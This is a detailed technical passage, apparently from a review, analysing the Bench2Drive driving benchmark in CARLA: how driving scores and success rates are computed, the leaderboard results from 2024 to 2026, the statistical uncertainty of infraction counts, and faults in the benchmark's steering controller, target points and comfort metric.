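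Under the current protocol, every successful route scores 100. The driving score therefore depends on two things, the success rate and the average score on the failed routes, F. With SR as a fraction from 0 to 1,

DS = 100 × SR + F × (1 − SR)

and so

F = (DS − 100 × SR) / (1 − SR)

An agent can have a driving score of 95.2 and still fail 29 of the 220 routes, a success rate of 86.8%. Its average score on the failed routes, F, is (95.2 − 86.8) / 0.132, or about 64. The agent therefore loses about 36 points on an average failed route, slightly less than the 40 it would lose for hitting a vehicle and then finishing.

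Agents that drive quite differently can have the same driving score. An agent that finishes every route but hits a vehicle on a quarter of them has a driving score of 90, and so does one that finishes every route but runs a stop sign on half of them. Their success rates are 75% and 50%, so the first agent looks better by that measure, although it causes 55 collisions and the second causes none. A fatal collision and a missed stop sign count equally as failures in the success rate. In the driving score, many clean routes can outweigh a few bad ones.

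Driving score and success rate can also rank real agents differently. SparseDriveV2 has a driving score of 89.15 and a success rate of 70.00% in the figures that Wang and colleagues collected, while BevAD has 88.11 and 72.73%, according to *BLUE*. SparseDriveV2 failed on six more routes but has the higher driving score because it averaged 64 on its failed routes, against BevAD's 56.

Under this formula, later agents score higher because they fail less often and, when they do fail, tend to get further or commit fewer infractions. UniAD-Base failed on 84% of the routes and averaged 35 points on those it failed, while BLUE failed on 24% and averaged 60.

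### The best scores from 2024 to late 2026

After the August 2024 retest, DriveAdapter had the best driving score, 64.22, and succeeded on a third of the routes. It was trained on Think2Drive's recordings and internal features. Hydra-NeXt, which also used data from Think2Drive, later scored 73.86.

Several agents then scored in the mid-eighties. SimLingo uses one camera and a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text), and it learned from PDM-Lite, a privileged expert that follows hand-written rules. HiP-AD, which uses six cameras and was trained on Think2Drive's data, scored slightly higher.

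The largest later jump in driving score came in December 2025, when *LEAD* (2025) introduced TransFuser v6. The agent scored 95 after training on a new dataset, also called LEAD, whose expert could not react to objects hidden from the student.

| Date | Agent | Expert behind the training data | DS | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | DriveAdapter | Think2Drive | 64.22 | 33.08% |
| 2025 | Hydra-NeXt | Think2Drive | 73.86 | 50.00% |
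| 2025 | SimLingo | PDM-Lite | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| 2025 | HiP-AD | Think2Drive | 86.77 | 69.09% |
| December 2025 | TransFuser v6 | LEAD expert | 95 | – |
| June 2026 | BLUE | PDM-Lite | 90.58 | 76.18% |
| November 2026 | AgentMoT | PDM-Lite | 94.48 | 85.45% |
| November 2026 | AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | PDM-Lite | 97.71 | 92.73% |

Some results in the table were not records at the time. *BLUE* presents its score of 90.58 as a new state of the art, but its main comparison omits TransFuser v6, which had scored higher six months earlier. *AgentMoT* (2026) claims only to be the best among agents trained on PDM-Lite's data.

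The highest score, 97.71, needs more caution. It comes from *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which left the weights of an existing agent, AutoMoT, unchanged and built a system around it. A small vision-language model proposes tasks such as passing an obstacle, and separate driving skills can then take over the steering or the speed. The combined system succeeded on 204 routes, one more than PDM-Lite, which reads the true state of the scene.

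But Huang and colleagues developed the system partly on the test routes. AI coding agents studied records of its drives and revised the skills, and the published average includes the routes used for this. On the routes held out of development, AutoMoT alone scored 97.63 and the full system scored 97.91. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the development routes, which evidently included the hard ones.

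They also tested the system on version 0.0.4 of the benchmark, which has 220 new routes for the same 44 scenarios. Before revising the system for these routes, they froze it and ran it on all of them. It raised AutoMoT's driving score from 84.3 to 95.1 and its success rate from 66.4% to 88.6%. The score of 95.1 is a better estimate than 97.71 of how the system handles unfamiliar routes with familiar scenarios. After revisions on the new routes, the driving score rose to 97.66.

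Bench2Drive results should now be reported with the benchmark's version number as well as the protocol, because scores can change between versions. From version 0.0.3 to 0.0.4, SimLingo's driving score rose by 1.5 points, while AutoMoT's fell by 5.4 and AgentMoT's by 2.2. The models being scored can also change. The laboratory that runs Bench2Drive has released new versions of its baseline agents, trained on a new dataset, in Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2DriveZoo V0.0.4*.

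### Why a stronger expert confounds the comparison

The training data improved as scores rose from 64 to the nineties, so better agents may not account for the whole rise. An agent that copied Think2Drive perfectly would also copy its failures. On the original 220 routes, Think2Drive has a driving score of 91.85 and a success rate of 85.41%, compared with 97.02 and 92.27% for PDM-Lite.

In the main table of *BLUE*, the ten agents trained on PDM-Lite's data have an average driving score of 86.5, and the eight trained on Think2Drive's data average 68.6. Factors other than the expert also contribute to this 18-point gap. Many of the Think2Drive agents are older, and the agents are not all independent, since BLUE extends SimLingo. HiP-AD did well with data from Think2Drive, the weaker expert. It scored 86.77, which is higher than SimLingo's score and well above AutoVLA's 78.84, though both of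 those agents used PDM-Lite's data.

An expert's consistency may matter as much as its score. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran both experts three times on the same hard-braking route. PDM-Lite drove at exactly the same speeds each time, whereas Think2Drive's speed at a given point had an average standard deviation of 3 metres per second. The training data from Think2Drive can therefore contain nearly identical scenes with different target speeds, and a student network trained to match all of them may predict a speed that the expert never chose.

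Their own agent learned to judge which speeds were safe instead of imitating speed. Its planning component raised UniAD's driving score by 28.5 points and VAD's by 32.7. The gains could mean that noisy speed examples had been lowering those agents' scores, but the component also changed other parts of the planning.

The amount of data varies too. The agent in *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) learned from about three million frames that its developers recorded with PDM-Lite, which is more than the whole official set and far more than the 950 clips used for the first results. Bench2Drive was meant to remove this difference between projects. To separate the effect of an agent's design from the effect of its data, researchers would have to train the same network on equal amounts of data from each expert.

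The first comparison includes one controlled test of what an expert contributes, though it concerns the expert's internal features, not its driving. With the same expert and clips, TCP-traj scored 59.90 when it also learned to reproduce Think2Drive's features and 49.30 when it did not, a difference of 10.6 points.

Bench2Drive's test routes lie in towns that also appear in the training data, such as CARLA's Town 12, so an agent may have seen the same junction or row of buildings many times before its test. This overlap affects agents of both kinds. Koran and colleagues compare it to a driverless service that operates only within a fixed area, and regard Bench2Drive as closer to a training benchmark than to a test in unfamiliar towns.

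Researchers who test an agent repeatedly on these 220 routes also risk overfitting to them. In February 2025, Jia and colleagues recommended using a set of ten routes, called Dev10, during development to avoid this. But those ten routes are among the 220, so a team that follows the advice still tunes its agent on part of the test.

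## What do violation counts measure, and how much driving do they rest on?

Every driving score and success rate starts from a log of infractions. The Leaderboard's software lists each route's infractions by type, with map coordinates, so a team can publish how many pedestrians its agent hit as well as its score. These counts are easier to interpret than a score out of 100, but they include only what the software registers as an infraction, and many are based on very little driving.

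### How CARLA detects an infraction

ScenarioRunner, the CARLA package that stages the scenarios, has a separate check for each type of infraction. It counts a collision when the ego vehicle's collision sensor registers contact, and logs whether the contact was with a pedestrian, a vehicle or a static object. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication* lists guardrails, poles, traffic lights and signs among the static objects.

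An agent runs a red light if it enters the junction during the red phase, and runs a stop sign if it fails to come to a complete stop. Rolling past a stop sign at walking pace therefore counts the same as passing it at full speed. *LeAD* (2025), a paper on a planner that uses a language model (not to be confused with *LEAD*), describes both rules.

The lane-departure rule measures the share of driving outside the route's lanes. Papers that count departures as events lose this information, because an agent that cuts a corner by two metres gets the same count of one as an agent that drives 100 metres outside its lane.

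An agent commits a failure-to-yield infraction if an emergency vehicle comes up behind it and does not get ahead of it. Bench2Drive has only five routes with this scenario, so even an agent that never yields commits few of these infractions.

The infraction total in the log can also include events that have no penalty of their own. For example, the total in CARLA's sample record is two, one for running a red light and one for leaving the route.

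CARLA's collision sensor mishandles some situations with pedestrians or bicycles in versions up to 0.9.15.2, according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-33903*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. The tests in *LEAD* used version 0.9.15, which is in that range. The entry gives no error rate, so nobody can correct published pedestrian counts for this flaw.

### Fault, impact speed and near misses

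CARLA's penalty formula has no term for how hard an impact was, who caused it, or how narrowly the ego vehicle missed someone. The code's only allowance for fault is to ignore collisions that happen while the ego vehicle is standing still. An agent gets no penalty if another car rolls into it while it is stopped at a red light, but a moving agent gets the full penalty even if another car hits it from behind.

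On the street with the parked van, the ego vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and needs 6.25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 6 metres ahead. An agent that brakes at once hits the pedestrian at 2 metres per second, and one that never brakes hits them at 10, with 25 times the kinetic energy. The log records one pedestrian collision in each case. If the pedestrian steps out 6.5 metres ahead, the agent that brakes at once stops 25 centimetres short and the log records no collision.

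NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans on recordings of real drives, counts only collisions for which it holds the ego vehicle responsible. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define three such cases:

- The ego vehicle hits something stationary.
- The front of the ego vehicle hits anything.
- The side of the ego vehicle hits something while it is in a junction or across more than one lane.

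One at-fault collision reduces the plan's score to zero, or halves it if the object is something like a traffic cone.

NAVSIM's traffic repeats the recording, as in nuPlan's non-reactive mode, so a car behind can't brake for the ego vehicle. NAVSIM therefore needs a rule for deciding which collisions are the agent's fault. Most CARLA traffic can brake, so a rear-end collision there is more likely to result from something the agent did, such as stopping abruptly. CARLA's count still includes some collisions that the agent could not avoid. NAVSIM's rule would not penalize an agent that caused a rear-end collision by braking for no reason.

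Such a rule can also find the agent at fault for a collision that was impossible to avoid once the danger appeared. NAVSIM counts the braking car that hits the pedestrian at 2 metres per second as at fault because its front made contact. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) observe that scenario tests often lack a principled way to separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions, and propose reference benchmarks that do so formally. No collision count can show whether the agent should have slowed down before it reached the van.

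NAVSIM measures near misses by projecting the ego vehicle forward at constant speed and heading. A plan fails this check if the projection hits something within 0.9 seconds. *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for several driving agents, deducts 15 points out of 100 for a near miss with a vehicle and 20 for one with a pedestrian. It defines a pedestrian near miss by the car's speed and its distance from the person. An at-fault collision or a red-light violation sets the score to zero.

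### Counts per route and per kilometre

Researchers divide infraction counts by different quantities. CARLA's summary of a full test gives infractions per kilometre, and *LEAD* plots them per 100 kilometres. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), which presents the agent BevAD, counts them per route. It classes lane departures and collisions with static objects as mainly steering errors, and running red lights, running stop signs and colliding with road users as mainly speed-control errors.

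The table shows how much the choice matters for an agent that finishes every route and has one collision per ten routes.

| Test | Route length | Collisions per route | Per km | Per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 150 m | 0.1 | 0.67 | 67 |
| Longest6 v2 | about 2 km | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Leaderboard 2.0 validation | 12.39 km | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.8 |

A rate per kilometre accounts for distance, but it can still make an agent that hardly drives look safe. Suppose one agent stalls 200 metres into a 12.39-kilometre route without hitting anything, and another finishes the route with two vehicle collisions. The first has zero collisions per route and per kilometre, while the second has 2 per route and 0.16 per kilometre. But such a route has about 100 scenarios, and the first agent has met only one or two of them. Readers need the route completion, 1.6% against 100%, to interpret either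 rate.

*LEAD* reports results for the validation routes in CARLA's Town 13. Among the agents trained on all towns, UniAD had the best average infraction penalty, 0.49, compared with 0.12 for TransFuser v6. It also had the best infraction coefficient, which adjusts for distance, at 0.30 compared with 0.20. But UniAD completed only 1.42% of the distance, about 176 metres per route, while TransFuser v6 completed 71.82%, or almost nine kilometres per route.

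Short drives can also produce violation rates far higher than we would expect over a longer distance. In CARLA's sample record, the agent ran one red light in about 135 metres, a rate of 7.4 per kilometre.

One type of infraction can also affect the count of another. A collision that leaves the agent stuck can also be logged as a timeout or a blocked vehicle. In *LEAD*, most types of infraction became rarer as the agent improved, but it strayed from its route more often because it steered back less strongly towards the next target point. When straying ends a drive, the agent has no chance to collide with anything later on the route.

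Two drivers with almost the same driving score can fail in different ways. The privileged experts PDM-Lite and LEAD have Bench2Drive driving scores of 97.0 and 96.8, but success rates of 92.3% and 96.6%. From these figures, the average score on failed routes is about 61 for PDM-Lite and about 6 for LEAD. A score of 61 is typical of a completed route with one vehicle collision. A score of 6 suggests that LEAD got stuck early or committed many infractions. Getting stuck seems more likely, since LEAD also completed less of Longest6 v2 than PDM-Lite (93% against 100%). Settling this would require infraction counts for each expert on the Bench2Drive routes.

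### What 33 kilometres can show

The 220 Bench2Drive routes add up to about 33 kilometres. If an agent finishes all of them without hitting a pedestrian, its true collision rate could still be well above zero. With collisions occurring at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in 33 kilometres is

e^(−33λ)

The chance of completing a full run without hitting a pedestrian falls to 5% when the true collision rate, λ, is about 0.09 per kilometre. Zero pedestrian collisions in one full run is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one every 11 kilometres on such routes. To lower that limit to one per 1,000 kilometres, the agent would have to drive about 3,000 kilometres without hitting anyone, or about 20,000 different routes of roughly 150 metres each.

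The limit per kilometre makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because most routes have no pedestrian crossing the road. If 20 routes do, a system that hits no one on those routes could still have a true rate of about one pedestrian hit in seven.

Vehicle collisions can be measured with less driving than pedestrian collisions because they are more common. Koran and colleagues collected 1,521 recordings of collisions on Leaderboard routes, of which 1,331 were with vehicles, 135 with static objects and 55 with pedestrians. At that ratio, a team that records 24 vehicle collisions might expect one pedestrian collision, but could easily record none or three.

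Success rates have a margin of error too. For a success rate p on n routes, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

TransFuser v6 succeeded on 86.8% of the 220 routes, with a margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way (82.3% to 91.3%). This margin treats the routes as a random sample of similar ones. Jia and colleagues chose five routes for each scenario, so the sample is not quite random, but the margin is a reasonable guide to how much the result might change on a new set.

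Results for single scenarios, such as those in *Bench2Drive-Plan*, are much less certain. An agent with a true success rate of 55% would pass all five routes of a scenario about one time in twenty.

The margin of error also affects rankings. BLUE's success rate is 3.5 points above BevAD's, a gap of about eight routes. If the two results were independent, the margin on that difference would be about 8 points. Because both agents drove the same routes, a route-by-route comparison could be more precise. If their outcomes differed on only eight routes and BLUE won them all, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If they differed on 40 routes and BLUE won 24, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time. Both cases give the same gap in success rates, so publishing the outcome of every route would help readers tell them apart.

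### Repeated runs and retrained networks

Rerunning the same network on the same routes usually gives a slightly different score. LEAD's *FAQ* puts the typical variation at 1 to 2 points of driving score on Bench2Drive, 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2 and about 1 in Town 13. Repeated runs show how reproducible a network's score is, but they add less evidence about safety than the extra distance suggests, because the agent meets the same 220 situations each time. Three clean runs covering 99 kilometres therefore don't justify dividing the limit of 0.09 by three.

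Retraining the same network from a different random seed helps show whether the method reliably produces a good driver or the first network was lucky. The guide *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* recommends at least three evaluations and warns that end-to-end agents often vary a lot between training runs. It reports that on an older CARLA benchmark, chance dominated the results until three networks were trained and each was tested three times. It also criticizes conference papers for returning to single seeds.

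The results for TransFuser v6 come from three trained networks, each tested once, so the spread between them mixes the effects of training with ordinary variation between runs. *LEAD* gives the agent's success rate as 86.8 ± 0.7. The 0.7 describes how much the three networks differed on the same routes, so although it is much smaller than the margin of 4.5 points, it doesn't show that the estimate is more precise. If the networks tended to fail on the same routes, averaging their results does little to show how the agent would do on other routes.

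Three networks are also too few to measure the spread well. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the published one. *LEAD* lists a success rate of 85.6 ± 0.0 for one set of sensors and 82.1 ± 3.6 for another. Both versions have an average driving score of 94.7, and the 3.5-point difference in success rate is no larger than the spread among the second version's networks.

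### Why these rates don't apply to ordinary driving

More driving on the same kind of route would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but the result would still be a violation rate for staged hazards. Bench2Drive stages one scenario every 150 metres, and the Town 13 routes have about eight per kilometre. The Waymo dataset WOD-E2E, which *LEAD* also uses, concentrates on critical events that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving.

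To estimate a collision rate for ordinary traffic, researchers would need to multiply how often each situation occurs per kilometre by how often the agent crashes in it, then add up the results. Bench2Drive gives some evidence about how often the agent crashes in each situation, but it fixes how often each situation appears by giving every scenario five routes.

Counting collisions without accounting for how often each scenario occurs can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent crashes on all five Bench2Drive routes of a scenario that occurs once every 10,000 kilometres in real traffic, and another crashes on one of the five routes of a scenario that occurs every kilometre. The first agent has five collisions on the benchmark and the second has one. But if these results reflected their true crash rates in those scenarios, the first would crash once every 10,000 kilometres in real traffic and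 the second once every five.

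## How can the test software change an agent's score?

Bench2Drive's software tells the agent where the route leads, can turn the agent's planned waypoints into steering, and calculates the scores after the drive. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found faults in all three functions. One fault raised UniAD's driving score by 34 points on a small set of routes but made almost no difference to VAD's.

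### Steering towards the target point

UniAD and VAD each plan a series of waypoints, which Bench2Drive's default controller converts into steering, throttle and brake. The controller calculates three possible steering angles, two of which matter here. One aims at a spot about 4 metres ahead on the agent's own path, and the other at the target point, a coordinate on the route that the benchmark supplies for navigation. The controller uses the target-point angle if it is the smaller of the two or if the tracking error is large.

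This rule should reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turns. But in some scenarios it replaced the agent's steering in more than half of all frames.

Suppose a van has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, and the agent plans to move 1.5 metres to the left over the next 4 metres, an angle of about 21 degrees. The target point is 60 metres ahead in the same lane, so its angle is close to zero. The controller uses the smaller angle, so the car drives at the van. This rule can also hide a bad plan. If an agent wrongly steers 5 degrees towards the kerb on a clear, straight road, the controller steers towards the target point instead and keeps the car in its lane. The test then can't show whether the agent would have recovered from its mistake.

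Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled the override and reran both agents on Dev10, the set of ten development routes. They also tested a constant-speed agent, which ignores all sensors and drives towards the target point at 5 metres per second. The table gives driving scores, with success rates in brackets. The last column includes a correction to the target points, explained below.

| Agent | Default software | Override removed | Override removed and target points corrected |
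|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 (30%) | 19.76 (0%) | 26.06 (10%) |
| VAD | 52.37 (30%) | 52.49 (30%) | 59.32 (30%) |
| Constant speed | 48.57 (20%) | – | – |

Without the controller's override, UniAD failed every route, so the controller had been doing much of its steering. VAD kept its score without the override because its own steering was good enough.

The constant-speed agent came within five points of both. It succeeded on two routes and averaged about 36 on the other eight, which is the score for finishing a route after hitting two vehicles. Bench2Drive already had a baseline without cameras, AD-MLP, which *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* describes as an explicitly unrealistic model for exposing flaws in a benchmark. AD-MLP failed every route, which had suggested that an agent needed to see the road to do well. The constant-speed agent is a harder baseline to beat,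 at least on Dev10, the only set of routes it drove.

UniAD's default score of 53.42 is defensible as a measure of UniAD and the controller together, since every agent may use the target point. It is less suitable for comparing network designs, which is how researchers use these scores, because the override helps some networks far more than others. The score of 19.76 may understate the quality of UniAD's plans, because Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed a stabilising rule without replacing it.

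Aghajanzadeh and colleagues suspect UniAD's planning component, which seemed to make little use of what the network had correctly perceived and predicted. Their companion paper, *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, supports this. They gave UniAD a new planning component and a controller that steers only along the planned path, and its score on Dev10 rose from 45.12 to 75.19. They also trained UniAD to recognise traffic light colours, so the new planning component may not account for the whole gain.

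The override can only affect agents that pass their waypoints to the default controller. Of the eight agents in *Comfortably Stuck*, only UniAD and VAD do. The privileged planners in *Bench2Drive-Plan* also use the official controller, so the override may have changed their scores.

### Target points that differ from those in training

The Leaderboard's software adds a point about every metre between a route's widely spaced points, each with its own command. At every step, the test software selects one point and gives the agent that point's position and command. The choice of point therefore also affects agents that use only the commands.

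In Bench2Drive's training data, the target point stays about 5 metres ahead of the car and moves forward smoothly. During a test, the software first removes most of the points from the route line, then selects the next remaining point more than 4 metres away. The target can therefore be far ahead, and it moves in jumps of tens of metres.

| Target points | Median distance | 95th percentile | Behind the car |
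|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4.94 m | 6.60 m | – |
| UniAD, default test | 64.60 m | 130.16 m | 13.7% |
| UniAD, corrected test | 6.28 m | 20.03 m | 0.9% |
| VAD, default test | 16.64 m | 48.82 m | 0.6% |
| VAD, corrected test | 6.09 m | 45.64 m | 12.7% |

An agent may therefore get a command at a place where it never got one in training. In one example from the paper, the command to turn right arrives early and the car begins to turn. At the junction, the command changes to "straight" when the car is already pointing into the side road. The agent has never seen this combination, and steering between the two directions could be dangerous.

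To correct the mismatch, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues kept all the points on the line and had their software move along them in one direction only. The software selects the first point ahead of the car that is at least 4.06 metres away, a distance they took from the training data before running any tests. This raised UniAD's score on Dev10 by 6.3 points and VAD's by 6.8.

The correction worked less well for VAD. In about one in eight frames, its target was behind the car and 44 to 53 metres away, because VAD had left the intended path and the route now led back behind the car.

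The two faults probably interact. If a car is half a metre from the centre of a straight lane, the angle to a target 5 metres ahead is almost 6 degrees, but the angle to one 65 metres ahead is less than half a degree. The controller uses the smaller angle, so distant targets should make it override the agent more often on straight roads. The experiments can't confirm this, because Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the target points only after removing the override.

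The mismatch could affect any agent that uses target points or commands, depending on how its developers recorded the training data. Nobody has yet checked this for the other six agents in the study.

### What ten routes can show

Each route in Dev10 is worth up to 10 points of driving score, so UniAD's loss of 34 points must come from at least four routes. Bad luck on one route alone cannot explain it. The gains from correcting the target points are weaker evidence, since a single route could account for either gain. The paper gives no error bars for these results.

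UniAD's starting score on Dev10 is also uncertain. *Comfortably Stuck* reports 53.42, but the companion paper from the same month reports 45.12, which is lower than the constant-speed agent's score. The lower figure may come from a retrained version of UniAD, though the companion paper doesn't mention retraining.

With both corrections, UniAD's score on the full 220 routes fell from its official 45.81 to 37.58, while VAD's rose from 42.35 to 46.18. UniAD lost about 18% of its score, compared with about half on Dev10. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues conclude that UniAD's standing on Bench2Drive is "largely an artifact" of the test software. That fairly describes the Dev10 result, but it looks too strong for the full benchmark.

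The comparison on 220 routes isn't controlled, because the two agents weren't rerun on those routes with the default software. But the same study's reruns of other agents were close to the published scores. TransFuser v6 scored 94.47, SparseDriveV2 scored 2 points below its published result, and SimLingo scored 2.6 points above its own. Differences between laboratories therefore probably don't explain all of UniAD's loss.

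The corrections also reverse the order of the two agents once more, putting VAD 8.6 points ahead.

### Comfort for cars that stand still

Bench2Drive took the limits for its comfort score from nuPlan, where drives are short and a single violation fails the whole drive. Almost every Bench2Drive route would fail under that rule, so Bench2Drive scores one-second segments instead.

The largest error in the calculation is a failure to convert units. CARLA measures turning in degrees and nuPlan sets its limits in radians, but Bench2Drive compares the numbers directly. One radian is about 57 degrees, so a car appears to turn about 57 times as fast as it does. For example, a car that takes five seconds to turn a right-angled corner turns at 18 degrees, or 0.31 radians, per second. If the limit were 1 radian per second, the car would be well within it, but Bench2Drive would compare 18 with 1 and fail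 the segment.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several other errors:

- The software smooths the measurements over 7 frames, or 0.35 seconds. nuPlan uses 0.8 seconds for acceleration and 1.5 for jerk, so more noise remains in Bench2Drive's values.
- It smooths each one-second segment separately, which distorts the values at both ends.
- It compares the rate of turning with a limit meant for the change in that rate.
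- It calculates jerk as if CARLA recorded 10 frames per second, when it records 20.

The paper reports that the last error doubles the measured jerk. But dividing each change in acceleration by 0.1 seconds when it took 0.05 seconds would halve the measured jerk, so the paper's description and conclusion don't match. The other errors still explain why ordinary driving fails the test.

Even with the calculation corrected, an agent can raise its comfort score by standing still, because a stationary car stays within every limit. Suppose two agents drive harshly for 15 seconds. One finishes its route and gets a comfort score of 0%. The other gets stuck, waits for 45 seconds and scores 75%.

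The proposed replacement divides each route into 100 equal parts, each about 1 to 2 metres long, and scores the share of parts that the agent drove comfortably. Waiting no longer affects the score. The table compares the two scores for all eight agents on the 220 routes. Orion is built around a language model, and CaRL is a privileged agent trained by reinforcement learning. UniAD and VAD drove with the corrected steering and target points.

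| Agent | Time stationary | Original comfort | Distance-based comfort | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8% | 22.8 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23.1% | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4% | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TransFuser v6 | 19.8% | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

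For five of the eight agents, the original comfort score is within two points of the percentage of time the car stood still. The correlation between the two is 0.97, but it falls to 0.66 when the calculation is corrected and to 0.06 when distance replaces time.

With eight agents, the usual 95% interval for the first correlation is about 0.82 to 0.99, so the fault in the original score is well established. For the correlation of 0.06, the interval is about −0.67 to 0.73, so the true relationship could still be strong in either direction. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also note that a low correlation only confirms that the correction works as designed and doesn't show that the new score measures comfort better.

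A separate check compared comfort with speed, on the assumption that faster driving should be less comfortable. The new score fell as speed relative to traffic rose (r = −0.69), though with eight agents this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlation was weaker for the original score (r = −0.41).

The original comfort score also tended to be lower for agents with higher driving scores (r = −0.73 across 20 published agents in the companion paper). The agent it rated most comfortable, TCP-ctrl, had a driving score of only 30.47. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues adjusted the comfort score for speed and found no clear relationship between it and driving score among their own eight agents. For example, Orion and VAD drove at almost the same speed relative to traffic, but Orion had better driving and comfort scores.

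The new score still has some of the old one's limitations. It keeps nuPlan's thresholds, which come from ordinary driving, although many Bench2Drive scenarios require hard braking or a sharp swerve. It also treats slight and severe violations the same. The scores change considerably with the number of parts each route is divided into, but the agents' ranking was the same with 10, 20, 50 or 100 parts.

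The comfort faults affect every agent's comfort score but leave driving scores and success rates unchanged. Researchers can correct old comfort scores without repeating any drives if they kept a frame-by-frame record of the car's motion, but none of the eight agents' public releases included that record.

### Different scores for the same agents

Published driving scores for UniAD and VAD on the 220 routes vary by about 12 points. *From Failures to Fixes* (2025) reports the lowest scores. It presents SERA, a method that uses a language model to choose training scenarios based on an agent's failures.

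| Source | UniAD | VAD | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, June 2024 | 37.72 | 39.42 | Slow-driving penalties, shorter time limit, wrong rear-camera position |
| Jia and colleagues, August 2024 | 45.81 | 42.35 | Current protocol, camera corrected |
| *From Failures to Fixes*, May 2025 | 33.64 | 34.21 | Unexplained |
| Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, October 2026 | 37.58 | 46.18 | No steering override, corrected target points |
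| *Bench2Drive-Plan*, November 2026, main comparison | 38.69 | 38.65 | Unexplained |
| *Bench2Drive-Plan*, November 2026, own test | – | 44.31 | Modified version of VAD |

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a software framework for training and testing driving agents, reproduced the published Bench2Drive scores of other agents to within 0.88 points. In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent from three random seeds and reported a score of 96.52 ± 0.65. Scores for weaker agents such as UniAD may vary more, since a score near 100 has little room to rise.

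The rise between June and August 2024 came from the new protocol and the camera fix. *Bench2Drive-Plan* reports a score of 44.31 for a version of VAD with its own object categories and 30 waypoints over three seconds, so this result isn't a repeat of the official test.

In *Bench2Drive-Plan*'s main comparison, five of the older agents, including UniAD and VAD, score 4 to 10 points below their August 2024 results, while SimLingo and HiP-AD match their published scores exactly. The lower scores may come from retrained networks, such as the new baseline versions that Thinklab-SJTU released for version 0.0.4 of the dataset. A harsher formula applied to the same drives probably isn't the reason, because UniAD and VAD have higher success rates than in August 2024.

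*From Failures to Fixes* also reports lower efficiency than the official results, at 98.5% instead of 129% for UniAD and 105% instead of 158% for VAD. SERA raised each agent's driving score by about 1.5 points, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. Even with SERA, UniAD was almost 11 points below its official driving score and VAD was almost 7 points below.

The choice of baseline can also change which agent a new method seems to help most. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured the gains from their planning component against the official scores, and found that VAD gained 32.7 points and UniAD 28.5. If they had used their own corrected scores as the baseline, UniAD would have gained 36.7 points and VAD 28.9.

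Jia and colleagues' scores from August 2024 were still on the public leaderboard in June 2026. The maintainers do not appear to have replied publicly to *Comfortably Stuck*, and their list of changes up to March 2026, seven months before the paper, includes no fix for the three faults. In a related question, *Training Data 10Hz vs CARLA Simulation 20Hz*, a user named sshouhua asked whether agents might have problems because their training data has half as many frames per second as the simulation. No one had answered by February 2026.

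The maintainers have sometimes left known errors in place to keep new results comparable with old ones. When a user reported in July 2024 that the rear camera's position was wrong, Jia and colleagues at first kept it for this reason, and corrected it two weeks later. That October, they left an error in the code that loads VAD's training data, expecting it to have no major effect. To correct the steering fault while keeping results comparable with older ones, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues suggest that papers that have used the default controller report the score without the override next to the original one.

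## How far do sensor-based agents score below privileged ones, and why?

On Bench2Drive, the best sensor-based agents score only about two points below the privileged experts. On 12-kilometre routes in an unfamiliar town, such an agent scores about a tenth as much as an expert. Both results come from *LEAD*, the December 2025 paper by Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues that introduced TransFuser v6.

The table compares the privileged expert PDM-Lite with the LEAD expert and TransFuser v6. The LEAD expert is a version of PDM-Lite that reacts, as far as possible, only to what its student could also detect. TransFuser v6 is that student, and the table shows its best version, which uses cameras, LiDAR and radar.

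| Test | Measure | PDM-Lite | LEAD expert | TransFuser v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive (150 m routes) | Driving score | 97.0 | 96.8 | 95.2 |
| | Success rate | 92.3% | 96.6% | 86.8% |
| Longest6 v2 (up to 2 km) | Driving score | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| | Route completion | 100% | 93% | 91% |
| Town 13 (12.39 km) | Driving score | 36.3 | – | 3.52 |
| | Route completion | 83.4% | – | 39.7% |

TransFuser v6 trained on data from the towns used in Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2. For the Town 13 test, its developers left out all data from that town.

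### How PDM-Lite drives

PDM-Lite has no neural network. It reads the simulator's state and applies fixed rules, which *DriveLM* (2023) and Zimmerlin's thesis describe:

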